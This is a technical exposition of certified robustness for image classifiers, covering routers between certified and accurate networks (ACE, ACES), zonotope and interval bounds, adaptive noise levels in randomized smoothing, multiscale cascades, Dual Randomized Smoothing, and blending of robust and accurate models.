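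Routing cannot raise certified accuracy above what the certification network achieves alone, because an image counts as certified only if the certification network certifies it and the router's choice is certified too. Any gain is in clean accuracy, on the images that go to the core network.

The composition rule is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. The certification network has to keep its label only at the points in the ball that the router sends to it, and the core network only at the rest. If the certification network's boundary in the example were at 1.8, and the core network predicted "cat" up to 2.5, the system would still return "cat" throughout the ball. The rule would not certify this, because it checks each part over the whole ball. A joint analysis of the three networks could, but it would have to cover the core network as well.

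### How the router avoids the cascade's problem

A cascade may switch models inside the ball around x because a member that certifies its label at x may be unable to certify nearby points. ACE's router doesn't need certificates at those points, since the certificate at x already guarantees the certification network's label there. To support the certificate at x, the router must send every point in the ball to that network, including points too close to its decision boundary to be certified. A useful router therefore has to select a region larger than the set of certifiable inputs, with a border at least ε away from the images whose certificates it should support.

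ACE can also make a prediction without running a certifier, whereas a cascade must run one before it can return a label. With a trained router, ACE runs the router and the chosen network once each, and a certifier has to run only when the user wants a certificate.

### Certifying a trained router

The first kind of router is a separate binary classifier. It computes a score h(x), and the system uses the certification network when h(x) exceeds a threshold t. The certifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the score over the ball. If l > t, the router picks the certification network for every input in the ball. If u ≤ t, it picks the core network for every input in the ball. If t lies between the bounds, they don't determine the choice, either because some perturbation changes it or because the bounds are loose.

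The released code computes these bounds with intervals, or boxes, for networks trained with interval bound propagation (IBP). For networks trained with COLT, a layer-by-layer form of adversarial training, it uses zonotopes, which also record how units depend on each other.

A zonotope represents the value of each unit as

c + a₁e₁ + … + a_n e_n,

where c is the centre, the a's are fixed coefficients, and each e can take any value from −1 to 1. All units share the same e's. For an ℓ∞ ball, pixel i starts as xᵢ + εeᵢ. Linear layers act on these expressions exactly, so two units that equal the same pixel cancel when subtracted, which they do not under interval arithmetic.

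A ReLU needs an approximation only when its input could be either negative or positive. If the input v lies between l < 0 and u > 0, let λ = u/(u − l). The output lies between λv and λ(v − l). The zonotope keeps the term λv, which preserves the dependence on the pixels, and adds one new variable e to cover the band between the two lines. For l = −1 and u = 3, λ is 0.75 and the band is 0.75 wide. Every such unit loosens the bounds somewhat, so a network with few of them is easier to certify.

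### Training labels for the router

The router predicts certification difficulty, meaning whether the certification network can correctly classify and certify an image. The most direct way to make training labels is to run that network's certifier on the training images and label each image 1 if the network succeeds at both, and 0 otherwise. The router then learns to predict this label from the image alone.

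Labels made this way are likely to be somewhat optimistic, because a network usually certifies more of the images it was trained on than new ones. A router trained on these labels may send too many new images to the certification network. The threshold can correct for this on average, but not for individual images.

Requiring a certificate is one of several ways to define an easy image. To train a router for a smoothed system, Horváth and colleagues labelled an image 1 if the certification network correctly classified at least a chosen share (50% or 95%) of its noisy copies.

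The router's choice must be stable as well as accurate. Certified training can provide this stability by penalizing the router's worst score over the ball, which is the lower bound l for an image with label 1 and the upper bound u for an image with label 0. The router therefore faces the same trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness as any other certified classifier. Its task is easier in one respect, because with only two classes a certifier has to bound only one margin. But there is no natural gap between easy and hard images in which to place the border.

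### The entropy router

The second kind of router needs no separate network. It converts the certification network's scores into class probabilities p₁ to p_K with the softmax function and computes their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The entropy H is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. The router picks the certification network when H is at most a threshold θ, so it treats confident predictions as easy cases. The certification network has to run on every input, and the core network runs only when H exceeds θ.

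To certify this choice, one needs an upper bound on the entropy over the whole ball. Bounds on the margins provide one. Suppose the top class leads every other class by at least m throughout the ball. Its probability is then at least

p = 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)).

For a given top probability, entropy is largest when the other classes share the remainder equally. This gives

H ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(K − 1).

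With ten classes and a lead of m = 5, p is about 0.943 and the entropy is at most 0.345, so a router with θ = 0.4 certifiably picks the certification network. With m = 4, the entropy bound rises to 0.719 and the router's choice is no longer certified. The lead has to be about 4.8 to bring the bound below 0.4, although any positive lead certifies the label.

For low thresholds, no better bounding method can remove this extra requirement entirely. When two classes tie for the top, neither has a probability above one half, so the entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. The scores change continuously with the input, so the label cannot change anywhere in the ball without passing through such a tie. If θ is below 0.693, a proof that the entropy stays below θ therefore also proves that the label is constant. But the certification network's label can be constant over the whole ball even when its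 entropy does not stay below θ, and the system loses the certificates of images where this happens.

The output entropy of an ordinary certified network may not separate easy images from hard ones. The released code therefore retrains the certification network with an entropy term added to its loss, typically with a weight of 0.5. The same network is then used for both certification and routing, and the retraining may reduce its accuracy or certified robustness.

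### Why the trained router did better

Horváth and colleagues report that the trained router performs much better than the entropy router in ACE's deterministic setting. Several differences between the routers probably contribute to this gap.

A trained router can learn from the certifier's results, whereas entropy measures only confidence at one point. A network may be confident at x and still have a decision boundary nearby. The trained router also has its own weights, so improving its choices does not change the certification network. Certifying its choice requires bounds on only one score, while entropy depends on the scores of all classes. Taking the worst-case score for each class separately can give a combination that no input in the ball produces.

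When both routers use randomized smoothing, the result reverses and the entropy router does better. This fits the explanation based on loose bounds, because smoothing counts the router's choices on noisy copies of the input and doesn't have to bound the entropy. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference matters, since the two settings also use different networks and training.

### Training the components

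The steps recommended by eth-sri train the parts separately and the router last:

1. Train the core network. The recipe uses adversarial training, which may help it resist attacks but proves nothing.
2. Train the certification network with IBP or COLT.
3. For a trained router, start from a copy of the certification network's weights and train it on the selection task. For an entropy router, retrain the certification network with the entropy term.

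Initializing the router from the certification network gives it features on which the bounds are already fairly tight. By default, the router also has the same architecture as that network. Optionally, one can retrain only the router's last layer, which should save computation but restricts the router to features learned for telling classes apart.

The IBP loss combines an ordinary term with a worst-case one:

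loss = κ · L(f(x), y) + (1 − κ) · L(z, y).

Here L is the usual classification loss and z is a list of worst-case scores, with the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all others. Training starts at κ = 1, which ignores robustness, and gradually lowers κ to its final value. It also increases ε step by step. According to the online guide *Certified Adversarial Training*, starting directly at a large ε often fails. Early in training, the bounds are so loose that the worst-case term does little to help the network learn.

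COLT attacks the network's internal layers as well as its input. At each stage, it computes a zonotope that contains all values a chosen layer can take over the ball, and searches this region for the point that most increases the loss. It trains the later layers on that point while keeping the earlier layers fixed, then moves one layer deeper. The region includes values that no real perturbation produces, so training against it accounts for the certifier's over-approximation.

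COLT's search can miss the worst point, just as an ordinary attack can, so the proof comes only from the zonotope bounds computed afterwards. The released code includes settings that penalize unstable ReLUs (those whose input may have either sign) and enlarge ε for the early layers. Both should leave more room for the approximations that accumulate deeper in the network.

The code also allows the certification network to work on smaller images than the core network, which reduces the computation needed for certification. The certificate remains valid if the downscaling step is part of the certified computation. For example, if each pixel in the smaller image is a weighted average of pixels in the original, changing every original pixel by at most ε changes each pixel in the smaller image by at most ε. A certificate for the smaller image at ℓ∞ radius ε therefore also holds for the original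 at that radius.

### Misrouted inputs

A routing mistake affects accuracy but never makes a certificate false. An easy image sent to the core network loses its certificate but is usually still classified correctly. A hard image sent to the certification network is still unlikely to get a certificate, and it is classified by the less accurate model. If that network's label is wrong but constant over the ball, the system can return a certified wrong answer.

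Suppose the certification network correctly classifies and certifies 60 of 100 test images, and the core network correctly classifies those 60 and 35 of the other 40. A perfect router, whose choice is certified at every image, would send those 60 images to the certification network and the other 40 to the core network. The system would then match the core network's clean accuracy of 95% and the certification network's certified accuracy of 60%.

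Now suppose the router sends only 45 of the 60 easy images to the certification network, along with ten hard ones. Certified accuracy falls by 15 points, to 45%, because the other 15 easy images go to the core network. Clean accuracy falls by only four points, to 91%, because the certification network classifies four of the ten hard images correctly and the core network would have classified eight correctly.

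Real systems fall short of the perfect case. The ACE system with 90.1% clean accuracy certified only about half as many CIFAR-10 images as the single residual network of Wong and colleagues at the same radius. A system also loses certified accuracy on images that it correctly routes to the certification network but whose routing it cannot certify. The certification network may have a valid certificate for its answer, but the system cannot use it.

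Accuracy under attack is harder to measure than clean or certified accuracy. Clean and certified accuracy depend only on each part's label and certificate, so one can evaluate the core network separately from the other parts and combine the results image by image. But an attack on an image routed to the certification network may need one perturbation that both switches the router and fools the core network. Separate tests may find one perturbation that does the first and another that does the second, even if no single perturbation does both. eth-sri therefore treats the accuracies under attack from separate evaluation as approximate lower bounds, which are typically well below the accuracy under a joint attack.

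### Setting the selection rate

The selection rate, the share of inputs sent to the certification network, determines how the system balances the two kinds of accuracy. The simplest way to change this rate is to adjust the router's threshold. Lowering t for a trained router, or raising θ for an entropy router, sends more images to the certification network. At a rate of zero the system is just the core network and provides no certificates, and at a rate of one it is just the certification network.

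Changing the threshold requires no retraining, and the bounds on the router's score remain valid. Suppose the score for an image is 0.5 and lies between −0.4 and 1.2 over the ball. With t = −0.5, the router certifiably picks the certification network. With t = 0, it still picks that network, but without a certificate, and with t = 1.5 it certifiably picks the core network. A designer can therefore compute the bounds once per image and calculate clean and certified accuracy for every threshold. However, each threshold defines a different system, and a certificate computed for one does not apply to another.

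The selection rate measured only at x can be misleading. At t = 0 this image counts as selected, but it cannot contribute to certified accuracy. The share of images with a certified selection never exceeds the ordinary selection rate, and the system's certified accuracy cannot exceed that share.

Another control is the weight that training gives to each label. Suppose a fraction q of images that look alike to the router have the label 1, and the loss counts mistakes on label 1 w times as heavily as mistakes on label 0. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the router's best estimate is

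wq / (wq + 1 − q),

which exceeds one half when q > 1/(1 + w). With w = 3, the router selects the certification network for any group in which more than a quarter of the images are easy. In this ideal case, changing the weight has the same effect as moving the threshold on q from one half to one quarter.

For a router with certified training, weighting the training loss and moving the decision threshold afterwards can have different effects. The weight shifts the decision boundary while the loss is still pushing images away from it. Moving the threshold after training may put the boundary among images that training had pushed away from the old one, so fewer of the router's choices can be certified. The weight may therefore give better certificates at a given selection rate, but each setting requires training a new router.

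## Routers certified by randomized smoothing

Deterministic proofs about a router are practical only for fairly small networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this limit because it treats the router as a classifier and needs only its choices on noisy copies of the input. In *Robust and Accurate*, Horváth and colleagues smooth both the router and the certification network to build a system called ACES. The core network is an ordinary accurate model that runs once, on the original image. Smoothing already takes about 100,000 network evaluations per image, so even a very large core network adds almost nothing to the total computation.

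### The ACES algorithm

ACES applies the CERTIFY procedure of Cohen and colleagues to both the router and the certification network, with the same noise level σ. This gives two lower bounds, p_S for the router's candidate choice and p_C for the certification network's candidate class. Each holds with confidence 1 − α/2. ACES then returns the output in the first applicable row of the table.

| Router's candidate | Condition | Output |
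|---|---|---|
| Certification network | p_S and p_C both exceed ½ | Its class, with radius σΦ⁻¹(min(p_S, p_C)) |
| Core network | p_S is at least ½ | The core network's label, with radius 0 |
| Either | p_C is at least ½ and both networks give the same label | That label, with radius 0 |
| Either | None of the above | No label (ACES abstains) |

Since both parts use the same σ, the radius in the first row is the smaller of their two radii, as the composition rule requires.

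Each lower bound is wrong with probability at most α/2. The union bound adds these probabilities, so the chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most α. Horváth and colleagues use α = 0.001, which allows each test an error probability of 0.0005. The stricter tests reduced the average certified radius (ACR) only slightly. With every ImageNet image sent to the certification network, ACR fell from 0.806 to 0.800 at σ = 0.5 and from 1.023 to 0.997 at σ = 1.0.

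When the router picks the core network, ACES makes no claim about nearby inputs, so the radius is zero. The third row applies when the router's votes are too evenly split to settle its choice. If the two networks agree at x, ACES returns their shared label, but the radius is again zero because they may disagree at a nearby input. If they disagree at x, ACES abstains. It also abstains when the router clearly picks the certification network but that network's own votes are too evenly split.

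A user who needs only a label can run PREDICT, which takes less computation and tests whether the top option leads the runner-up by more than chance would explain. This test is easier to pass than CERTIFY's requirement of a lower bound above one half, so PREDICT abstains less often. In the ImageNet test at σ = 0.5 with every image sent to the certification network, accuracy was 57.2% under PREDICT and 55.4% under CERTIFY.

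### Changing the threshold after sampling

Horváth and colleagues mainly use an entropy router. For each noisy copy, the certification network computes its class scores once. The class with the top score gets a vote, and comparing the entropy of the scores with the threshold θ gives a vote on routing. The router divides the entropy by its maximum, so θ lies between 0 and 1.

The network evaluations do not depend on the threshold θ, so a designer who stores the entropy for every noisy copy can try another threshold just by recounting the votes and recomputing the bounds. Replacing the core network takes one new evaluation per image. Certifying and predicting 500 ImageNet images at more than 100 thresholds took 23.8 hours on one graphics card, or nearly three minutes per image.

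A separately trained router allows the same shortcut but has to process every noisy copy itself. It was also less effective. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the entropy router achieved an ACR of 0.358 with 90.4% clean accuracy, while the best separately trained router reached an ACR of 0.356 only when its clean accuracy dropped to 83.2%.

Horváth and colleagues found that for most images, nearly all noisy copies led to the same routing choice, which gives the router the largest radius the sample size allows. Routing can still limit certified accuracy. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and θ = 0.1, ACES certifiably picked the certification network for 45.0% of images at radius 0, but for only 31.8% at radius 1.0. It correctly certified 28.2% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 42.2% for the certification network alone. Nearly nine in ten of the images certifiably routed to that network at radius 1.0 were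 also correctly certified, so most of the loss came from routing.

The threshold must be the same for all inputs. If a user picked the θ that gave the largest radius for each image, a small perturbation could change the best θ and therefore which network answers. Choosing σ separately for each input creates the same problem.

### Why the best noise level for each input is unsound

The best σ differs from image to image, but smoothing each input with several values of σ and keeping the result with the largest radius can produce a false certificate.

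When the input moves by a distance t, the quantity σΦ⁻¹(p) changes by at most t, where p is the share of noisy copies that the base classifier assigns to some class. Suppose that at x, smoothing with σ = 0.25 gives "cat" with a radius of 0.6, and smoothing with σ = 1.0 gives "dog" with a radius of 0.4. The system returns "cat" with a claimed radius of 0.6. But a perturbation only slightly longer than 0.1 can bring the first radius below 0.5 and the second above 0.5. The system then switches to σ = 1.0 and returns "dog", much as an ordinary cascade can switch members.

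If σ is constant over the certified ball, the system behaves like one ordinary smoothed classifier there, and the usual certificate applies.

The same problem affects the common practice of plotting the best certified accuracy over several values of σ at each radius. Jeong and Shin (2023) object in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* that such a curve does not describe an actual classifier, because achieving it would require knowing the right σ for each input in advance.

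### Stored regions and restricted variation

Alfarra and colleagues proposed choosing σ separately for each test input. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) points out that the original analysis is unsound because it does not cover the whole procedure. A later version of the procedure is sound because it stores past inputs.

Wang and colleagues also use stored regions. According to Sun and colleagues, the method creates and stores ℓ2 balls as test inputs arrive and assigns each ball a fixed σ. σ is therefore constant within each region, but the system must keep the regions in memory and cannot process inputs in parallel. The result for an input can also depend on which inputs came before it.

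Súkeník and colleagues instead let σ vary slowly with the input and account for the variation in the proof. They found that the usual style of proof allows very little variation, because it has to allow for a base classifier that treats noisy copies of x and noisy copies of a perturbed input as differently as possible. In high dimensions, even a small difference in σ makes the two sets of copies easy to tell apart. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a noise vector with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 13.9, rarely more than 0.5 higher or lower. Raising σ by 5% increases the typical length to about 14.5. A worst-case base classifier can therefore recognize which σ produced a noisy copy and vote accordingly.

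Their method sets σ according to the distance between the test input and the training inputs. Lyu and colleagues found no benefit from it in their experiments. On 200 CIFAR-10 images, its clean accuracy was 2.0 to 4.5 percentage points lower than that of standard smoothing.

### The multiscale cascade

Jeong and Shin arrange smoothed classifiers with different noise levels in a cascade that starts with the largest σ. If one class receives more than half the votes at that noise level, the cascade returns it. Otherwise it tries the next smaller σ, and it abstains if no noise level produces a majority. The smoothed classifiers all share one diffusion model, which removes the noise, and one ordinary image classifier.

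Suppose the cascade stops at noise level σ_k and returns the label y. Let p be a lower bound on the share of votes for y at σ_k. For each larger noise level σ_j and each other class c, let q_{j,c} be an upper bound on the share of votes for c. The certified radius is the smallest of

σ_k Φ⁻¹(p) and σ_j Φ⁻¹(1 − q_{j,c}), for all σ_j > σ_k and all c ≠ y.

The first term is the distance within which y keeps its majority at σ_k, so the cascade never moves on to a smaller σ. The other terms are the distances within which no wrong class can gain a majority at a larger σ, so the classifiers there can only return y or pass the input on.

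An ordinary cascade has neither protection. At a perturbed input, an earlier member may certify a different label, or the answering member may fail to certify. Jeong and Shin avoid the second problem by making a majority the condition for answering, since the smoothing theorem guarantees that the majority holds throughout the radius. Their formula is valid for a threshold of one half, which they use in their main experiments. A higher threshold p₀ would reduce the first term to σ_k(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₀)).

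These extra conditions can make the radius much smaller. Suppose the classifier at σ = 1.0 gives no class a majority, with 40% of votes for "dog", and the classifier at σ = 0.5 then gives 90% of votes to "cat". Ignoring sampling error, the classifier at σ = 0.5 has a radius of 0.64. But "dog" could gain a majority at σ = 1.0 after a perturbation of length Φ⁻¹(0.6), or about 0.25, so the cascade's radius is about 0.25.

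On CIFAR-10, a single classifier with σ = 1.0 had a clean accuracy of 48.6%. Adding classifiers with σ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25 in a cascade raised this to 80.5%. The share of images without a majority fell from 43.8% to 5.0%, but the share with a majority for a wrong class rose from 7.6% to 14.5%, and these wrong answers may carry a certificate.

A confident mistake at a large σ is especially harmful because the cascade stops there. Jeong and Shin fine-tune the diffusion model to make such mistakes rarer. When two noisy copies of a training image lead to the same wrong class, an added loss pushes their predictions apart, so the classifier is more likely to find no majority and pass the image on. Another rewards confidence in the correct class. The two losses raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21.7% to 25.0%, while clean accuracy fell slightly, to 79.6%.

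Cascades of separately trained networks did worse. With plain training on noisy images, clean accuracy was 87.0% for the σ = 0.25 network alone and 70.7% for the cascade. With consistency training, the figures were 84.9% and 57.6%. Jeong and Shin suggest that separately trained networks disagree too often, which is a reason to share a denoiser.

Sun and colleagues criticize the cascade for always using the largest σ that gives an answer. If the correct class receives 55% of the votes for an image at σ = 1.0 and 99% at σ = 0.25, the radii are about 0.13 and 0.58. The cascade stops at σ = 1.0 and returns the smaller radius.

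### Dual Randomized Smoothing

Sun and colleagues train a separate network, the noise estimator, to predict the best noise level σ for each input from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. This network is a router, and they certify its choice with randomized smoothing. The system first smooths the estimator with a fixed noise level σ_e to obtain σ(x), then smooths the classifier with σ(x) to obtain the label.

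Their Theorem 4.1 states the condition under which this is valid. Fix an input x₀ and suppose that σ(x) is constant within distance R_σ of x₀. Let R_c be the usual certified radius of the classifier at x₀ with noise level σ(x₀). The system then keeps its prediction at every x with

‖x − x₀‖ < min(R_σ, R_c).

The noise level may vary in any way outside the ball. Sun and colleagues prove the theorem from the fact that σΦ⁻¹(p) changes by at most the distance the input moves. As long as σ is constant, the top class's value can fall, and a rival's can rise, by at most that distance. The rival's value therefore stays below the top class's within R_c.

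Sun and colleagues credit this style of proof with avoiding the restrictions that Súkeník and colleagues found. The more important difference seems to be the condition on σ. Inside the ball, the system is identical to a standard smoothed classifier with σ fixed at σ(x₀), so Cohen and colleagues' original theorem also gives the result. The hard part is showing that σ is constant there, which smoothing the estimator achieves. Sun and colleagues also formalized their theorems and proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

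Theorem 4.2 accounts for sampling. If R_c is valid with probability at least 1 − α and R_σ with probability at least 1 − β, the combined radius is valid with probability at least 1 − α − β. As in ACES, the proof uses the union bound, which does not require the two failures to be independent, so both tests may use the same noisy copies.

For example, suppose the total failure probability is 0.001, split equally, and each test uses 100,000 noisy copies:

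1. The estimator, smoothed with σ_e = 1.0, picks σ = 0.5 on 80% of copies. At confidence 0.9995, the certified radius of this choice is R_σ = 0.827.
2. The classifier, smoothed with σ = 0.5, returns "cat" on 99% of copies. At confidence 0.9995, its certified radius is R_c = 1.144.
3. The system returns "cat" with the smaller radius, 0.827. The chance that this certificate is wrong is at most 0.0005 + 0.0005 = 0.001.

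The router limits the system's certified radius here. If the estimator had picked σ = 0.5 on 99% of copies, R_σ would have been 2.288 and the system would have kept the classifier's full radius of 1.144.

Splitting the failure probability between the router and the classifier matters far less than the router's consistency. At σ = 1.0 and 99% of votes, a single test with a failure probability of 0.001 gives a radius of 2.290. Splitting that probability equally gives 2.288, and leaving only a fifth of it for the classifier gives 2.285.

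### Training the noise estimator

To make training labels, Sun and colleagues certify each training image at every candidate σ and record the radii. They discard images that get no certificate at any σ. This step needs only 100 noisy copies per image. Using 10,000 copies took 100 times as much computation and hardly changed the results. Using 20% of the training images also had little effect.

The simplest label is the σ with the largest radius, but that treats all mistakes alike. Suppose the radii at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 are 0, 1.6 and 0 for one image, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for another. The best σ is 0.5 for both. A wrong choice removes the certificate of the first image but costs the second only 0.1. Sun and colleagues therefore use soft labels, which give each candidate the weight

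y_i = exp(R_i) / Σ_j exp(R_j),

where R_i is the radius at candidate σ_i. The weights are about 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14 for the first image, and 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32 for the second. The estimator thus has a strong reason to be right about the first image and little reason to distinguish the options for the second.

A second term, the consistency loss, makes the estimator's choice more stable. As in consistency training, it penalizes differences between the outputs for noisy copies of one image. It also penalizes an average output that is spread over several candidate σ values. Its weight is larger for images that the classifier can certify at a large radius, because a small router radius would reduce the overall certified radius more for those images. Training also gives extra weight to images whose best σ is rare.

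After training the estimator, Sun and colleagues fine-tune the classifier on noisy images, using the σ the estimator picks for each image. One round was usually enough. For CIFAR-10, they then trained the estimator again for the improved classifier, and the whole process took about 19.5 hours on one graphics card. For ImageNet, making the labels alone took 42.2 hours on 128 cards, or about 5,400 card-hours.

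### Routing among expert models

Theorem 4.2 allows a different classifier at each noise level, so a designer can assign a different pretrained expert to each σ. The noise estimator then selects both the noise level and the model. Only the estimator needs retraining when an expert changes.

Sun and colleagues tested this with one expert for σ = 0.25 and one for σ = 1.0. They improved the combined system's trade-off by replacing both experts with stronger models, but had to drop the extra weight for rare noise levels. The router can only select from its experts, so the system cannot do better on any group of inputs than the expert assigned to that group.

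Unlike ACES, this system can certify an input whichever model it selects, and it allows more than two models. But it has no ordinary uncertified network, so even its most accurate expert has to classify noisy images.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a smoothed router could also select among models with deterministic certificates, but they did not test this. The router's certificate would have to cover the same perturbations as the selected model's. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 0.43, so the router would need an ℓ2 radius of at least that size to support an ℓ∞ certificate of 2/255. For 8/255, it would need about 1.74.

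### How often the router limits the radius, and what it costs

To see which part limits the certificate, Sun and colleagues computed R_σ − R_c for each CIFAR-10 test image. A negative value means that the router's radius is smaller. They plot the distribution of these values but don't give the percentage that are negative. Soft labels reduced the share of negative values, and the consistency loss reduced it much further. Both also made the estimator less likely to pick the best σ, but this was a reasonable trade-off because a slightly worse σ usually does little harm, whereas an unstable choice can remove most of the radius.

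With the same pretrained classifier, smoothing with a fixed σ of 0.25 certified 57.0% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, while Dual Randomized Smoothing certified 41.3%. A perfect router would have certified at least as many images as any fixed σ. At least 15.7% of the images therefore lost their certificate at this radius because the estimator picked a worse σ or its own radius was too small. Fine-tuning the classifier recovered about four percentage points.

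Offering more noise levels does not necessarily help. Adding 0.75 to the list of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 19.9% to 15.7%, probably because the estimator had more options to confuse. Removing 1.0 raised it to 25.9%, but the system could then certify no images at radius 1.75 or above. Part of this gain probably comes from the estimator's own noise level, σ_e, which Sun and colleagues set to the largest σ on the list so that the router can support the largest radii. Including 1.0 therefore means the estimator sees every image under strong noise, even images that need only a small σ.

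The table shows the average time to certify one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies on a single graphics card.

| Method | Seconds per input |
|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 14.07 |
| Multiscale cascade | 20.21 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 22.58 |

Dual Randomized Smoothing takes about 60% longer than standard smoothing. Its time is the same for every image, while the cascade takes 14.07 seconds if it stops at the first noise level, 28.14 at the second and 42.21 at the third. An estimator with 20 layers instead of 110 worked almost as well, so the extra time could probably be reduced.

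### Composing noisy steps

ACES and Dual Randomized Smoothing both need to show that an intermediate choice stays the same over the ball. This is unnecessary if the base classifier contains a router that chooses a network separately for each noisy copy, because the certificate then comes from the final votes. However, such a router receives only the noisy copy, so it cannot send the original image to an accurate core network or change the noise level.

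Lyu and colleagues extend this idea to several steps, each of which receives the input with fresh noise and may depend on the results of earlier steps. The certificate uses differential privacy, a theory that measures how much a randomized computation can reveal about its input. If the computation's output distributions for x and a perturbed input are similar enough, both inputs must have the same majority label.

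For a step that adds Gaussian noise of level σ_i, the measure of what an observer can learn about a perturbation of length r is μ_i = r/σ_i. A known theorem gives the total over k steps as the square root of μ₁² + … + μ_k², even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. It follows that the whole procedure has the same certificate as standard smoothing with the noise level

σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²).

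For example, two steps with noise levels of 0.707 each have the same certificate as one step with σ = 0.5. Averaging two independent noisy copies at 0.707 would also reduce the noise to 0.5, so letting the second step depend on the first does not reduce the certified radius. All the steps together produce one vote, so the procedure needs only one statistical test and does not have to divide α.

The theorem fixes each step's noise level in advance, so it does not solve the problem of choosing σ for each input. Lyu and colleagues use the theorem to decide which parts of an image to examine. In the first step, a network takes a noisy copy of the image and produces a mask w, which gives each pixel value a weight between 0 and 1. The second step multiplies the original image by the mask and adds new noise. The classifier receives a weighted average of the two noisy images.

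Masking helps against ℓ∞ perturbations. If every pixel value can change by at most r, the masked image changes by at most r‖w‖₂ in ℓ2 norm. Without the mask, the change could be r√d, where d is the number of pixel values. The second step can therefore reduce its noise by the factor ‖w‖₂/√d without weakening the certificate. A mask that keeps a quarter of the pixels and removes the rest halves the noise, even on the pixels it keeps. Masking doesn't allow this reduction for ℓ2 certificates, because an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole change on the pixels that the mask keeps.

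The benefit depends on how much of the image is irrelevant. Lyu and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 images on larger backgrounds of 96 × 96 pixels, where their method reached 56.3% clean accuracy at σ = 1.0 and the best alternative reached 41.3%. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, a fixed mask did slightly better than the adaptive one (73.9% against 72.6%). For detecting whether a person's mouth is slightly open, certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004, about one brightness level, rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. On ImageNet, it rose only from 48.9% to 50.5% at a radius of 0.001.

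The CIFAR-10 experiments allowed a failure probability of 0.05 per image, much higher than the usual 0.001. Certifying one ordinary CIFAR-10 image took about 26 seconds, compared with 12 for standard smoothing on the same hardware.

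## Blending a robust and an accurate classifier

A router hands each input to one of two models. Blending instead runs both models on every input and mixes their class probabilities. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, mix an accurate model g, which may have no robustness at all, with a robust model h:

f_i(x) = (1 − α) g_i(x) + α h_i(x).

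Here g_i(x) and h_i(x) are the probabilities that the two models assign to class i, and α is the weight on the robust model. The system predicts the class with the highest mixed probability. Both models can be pretrained, and changing α requires no retraining. Only h contributes bounds to the certificate, whereas every member does in an average of certified networks.

### The margin condition

Let y be the class that h predicts at x. At any point in the perturbation ball, the blend's margin for y over another class i is

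(1 − α)(g_y − g_i) + α(h_y − h_i).

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so g_y − g_i is at least −1, whatever an attacker does to g. The blend's margin is therefore positive whenever

h_y − h_i > (1 − α)/α.

If h satisfies this for every other class throughout the ball, the blend returns y everywhere in it. With α = 0.8, the robust model's margin has to stay above 0.25. With α = 0.5, it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the certificate requires α above one half.

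No smaller margin is enough without further knowledge of g. If h's margin over some class is below (1 − α)/α at any point in the ball, a model g that assigns that class probability 1 there would change the prediction.

The argument also explains why Bai and colleagues mix probabilities rather than logits. An attacker could push g's logits arbitrarily high, so no fixed margin of h would be enough to outweigh them. Mixing probabilities also gave better results in their experiments.

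The certificate covers only the class that h predicts. When g overrides h, the blend's prediction may be correct, but it is not certified. As with a routed system, the blend can therefore improve on the robust model alone only in clean accuracy.

### From margins to radii

Suppose the probability h_i has Lipschitz constant L_i. A perturbation of length r can then reduce the margin between y and i by at most (L_y + L_i)r. The certified radius is the smallest value, over all other classes i, of

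(h_y(x) − h_i(x) − (1 − α)/α) / (L_y + L_i).

For example, if the margin is 0.65 and both constants are 1, h alone has a radius of 0.325. With α = 0.8, the blend has a radius of 0.2.

Interval bounds can also provide the margin. If the top logit leads every other by at least m throughout the ball, the probability margin is at least (1 − e^(−m)) / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)) for K classes. With ten classes and α = 0.8, a lead of about 1.47 is enough.

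For a smoothed robust model with noise level σ, top probability p and runner-up probability q, Bai and colleagues prove a tighter radius than the Lipschitz one:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(αp) − Φ⁻¹(αq + 1 − α)).

With α = 1, this is the standard smoothing formula. For σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, it gives a certified radius of 0.64 for h alone and 0.29 for a blend with α = 0.8. The Lipschitz formula gives only 0.17 for the same blend.

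The smoothing formula is valid but still gives up more than it needs to. Since αp cannot exceed α, the radius can never exceed σΦ⁻¹(α), or 0.42 in this example, however confident h is. A better bound comes from applying the smoothing theorem to h first and the margin condition afterwards. After a perturbation of length r, the top class has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), and each rival has at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). With q = 1 − p, the margin condition holds for every r below

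σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2α))).

This raises the blend's radius from 0.29 to 0.48. For p = 0.99, the radius rises from 0.41 to 1.00, not far below the 1.16 of h alone.

### Certified accuracy

The certified experiments test whether a heavily smoothed model blended with an accurate one is better than a model with less smoothing. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023), the conference version of the work, uses a network with 97.25% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the accurate model. It blends this network with a smoothed model, using a fixed α chosen so that the blend has the same clean accuracy as another smoothed model with a smaller σ.

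When both systems used the Lipschitz formula, the blend certified more images than the plain smoothed model at large radii and fewer at small ones. The smoothing formula gave both systems larger radii, and with it the plain smoothed model certified more images than the blend. The longer paper reports the same pattern with a more accurate partner classifier (98.50%).

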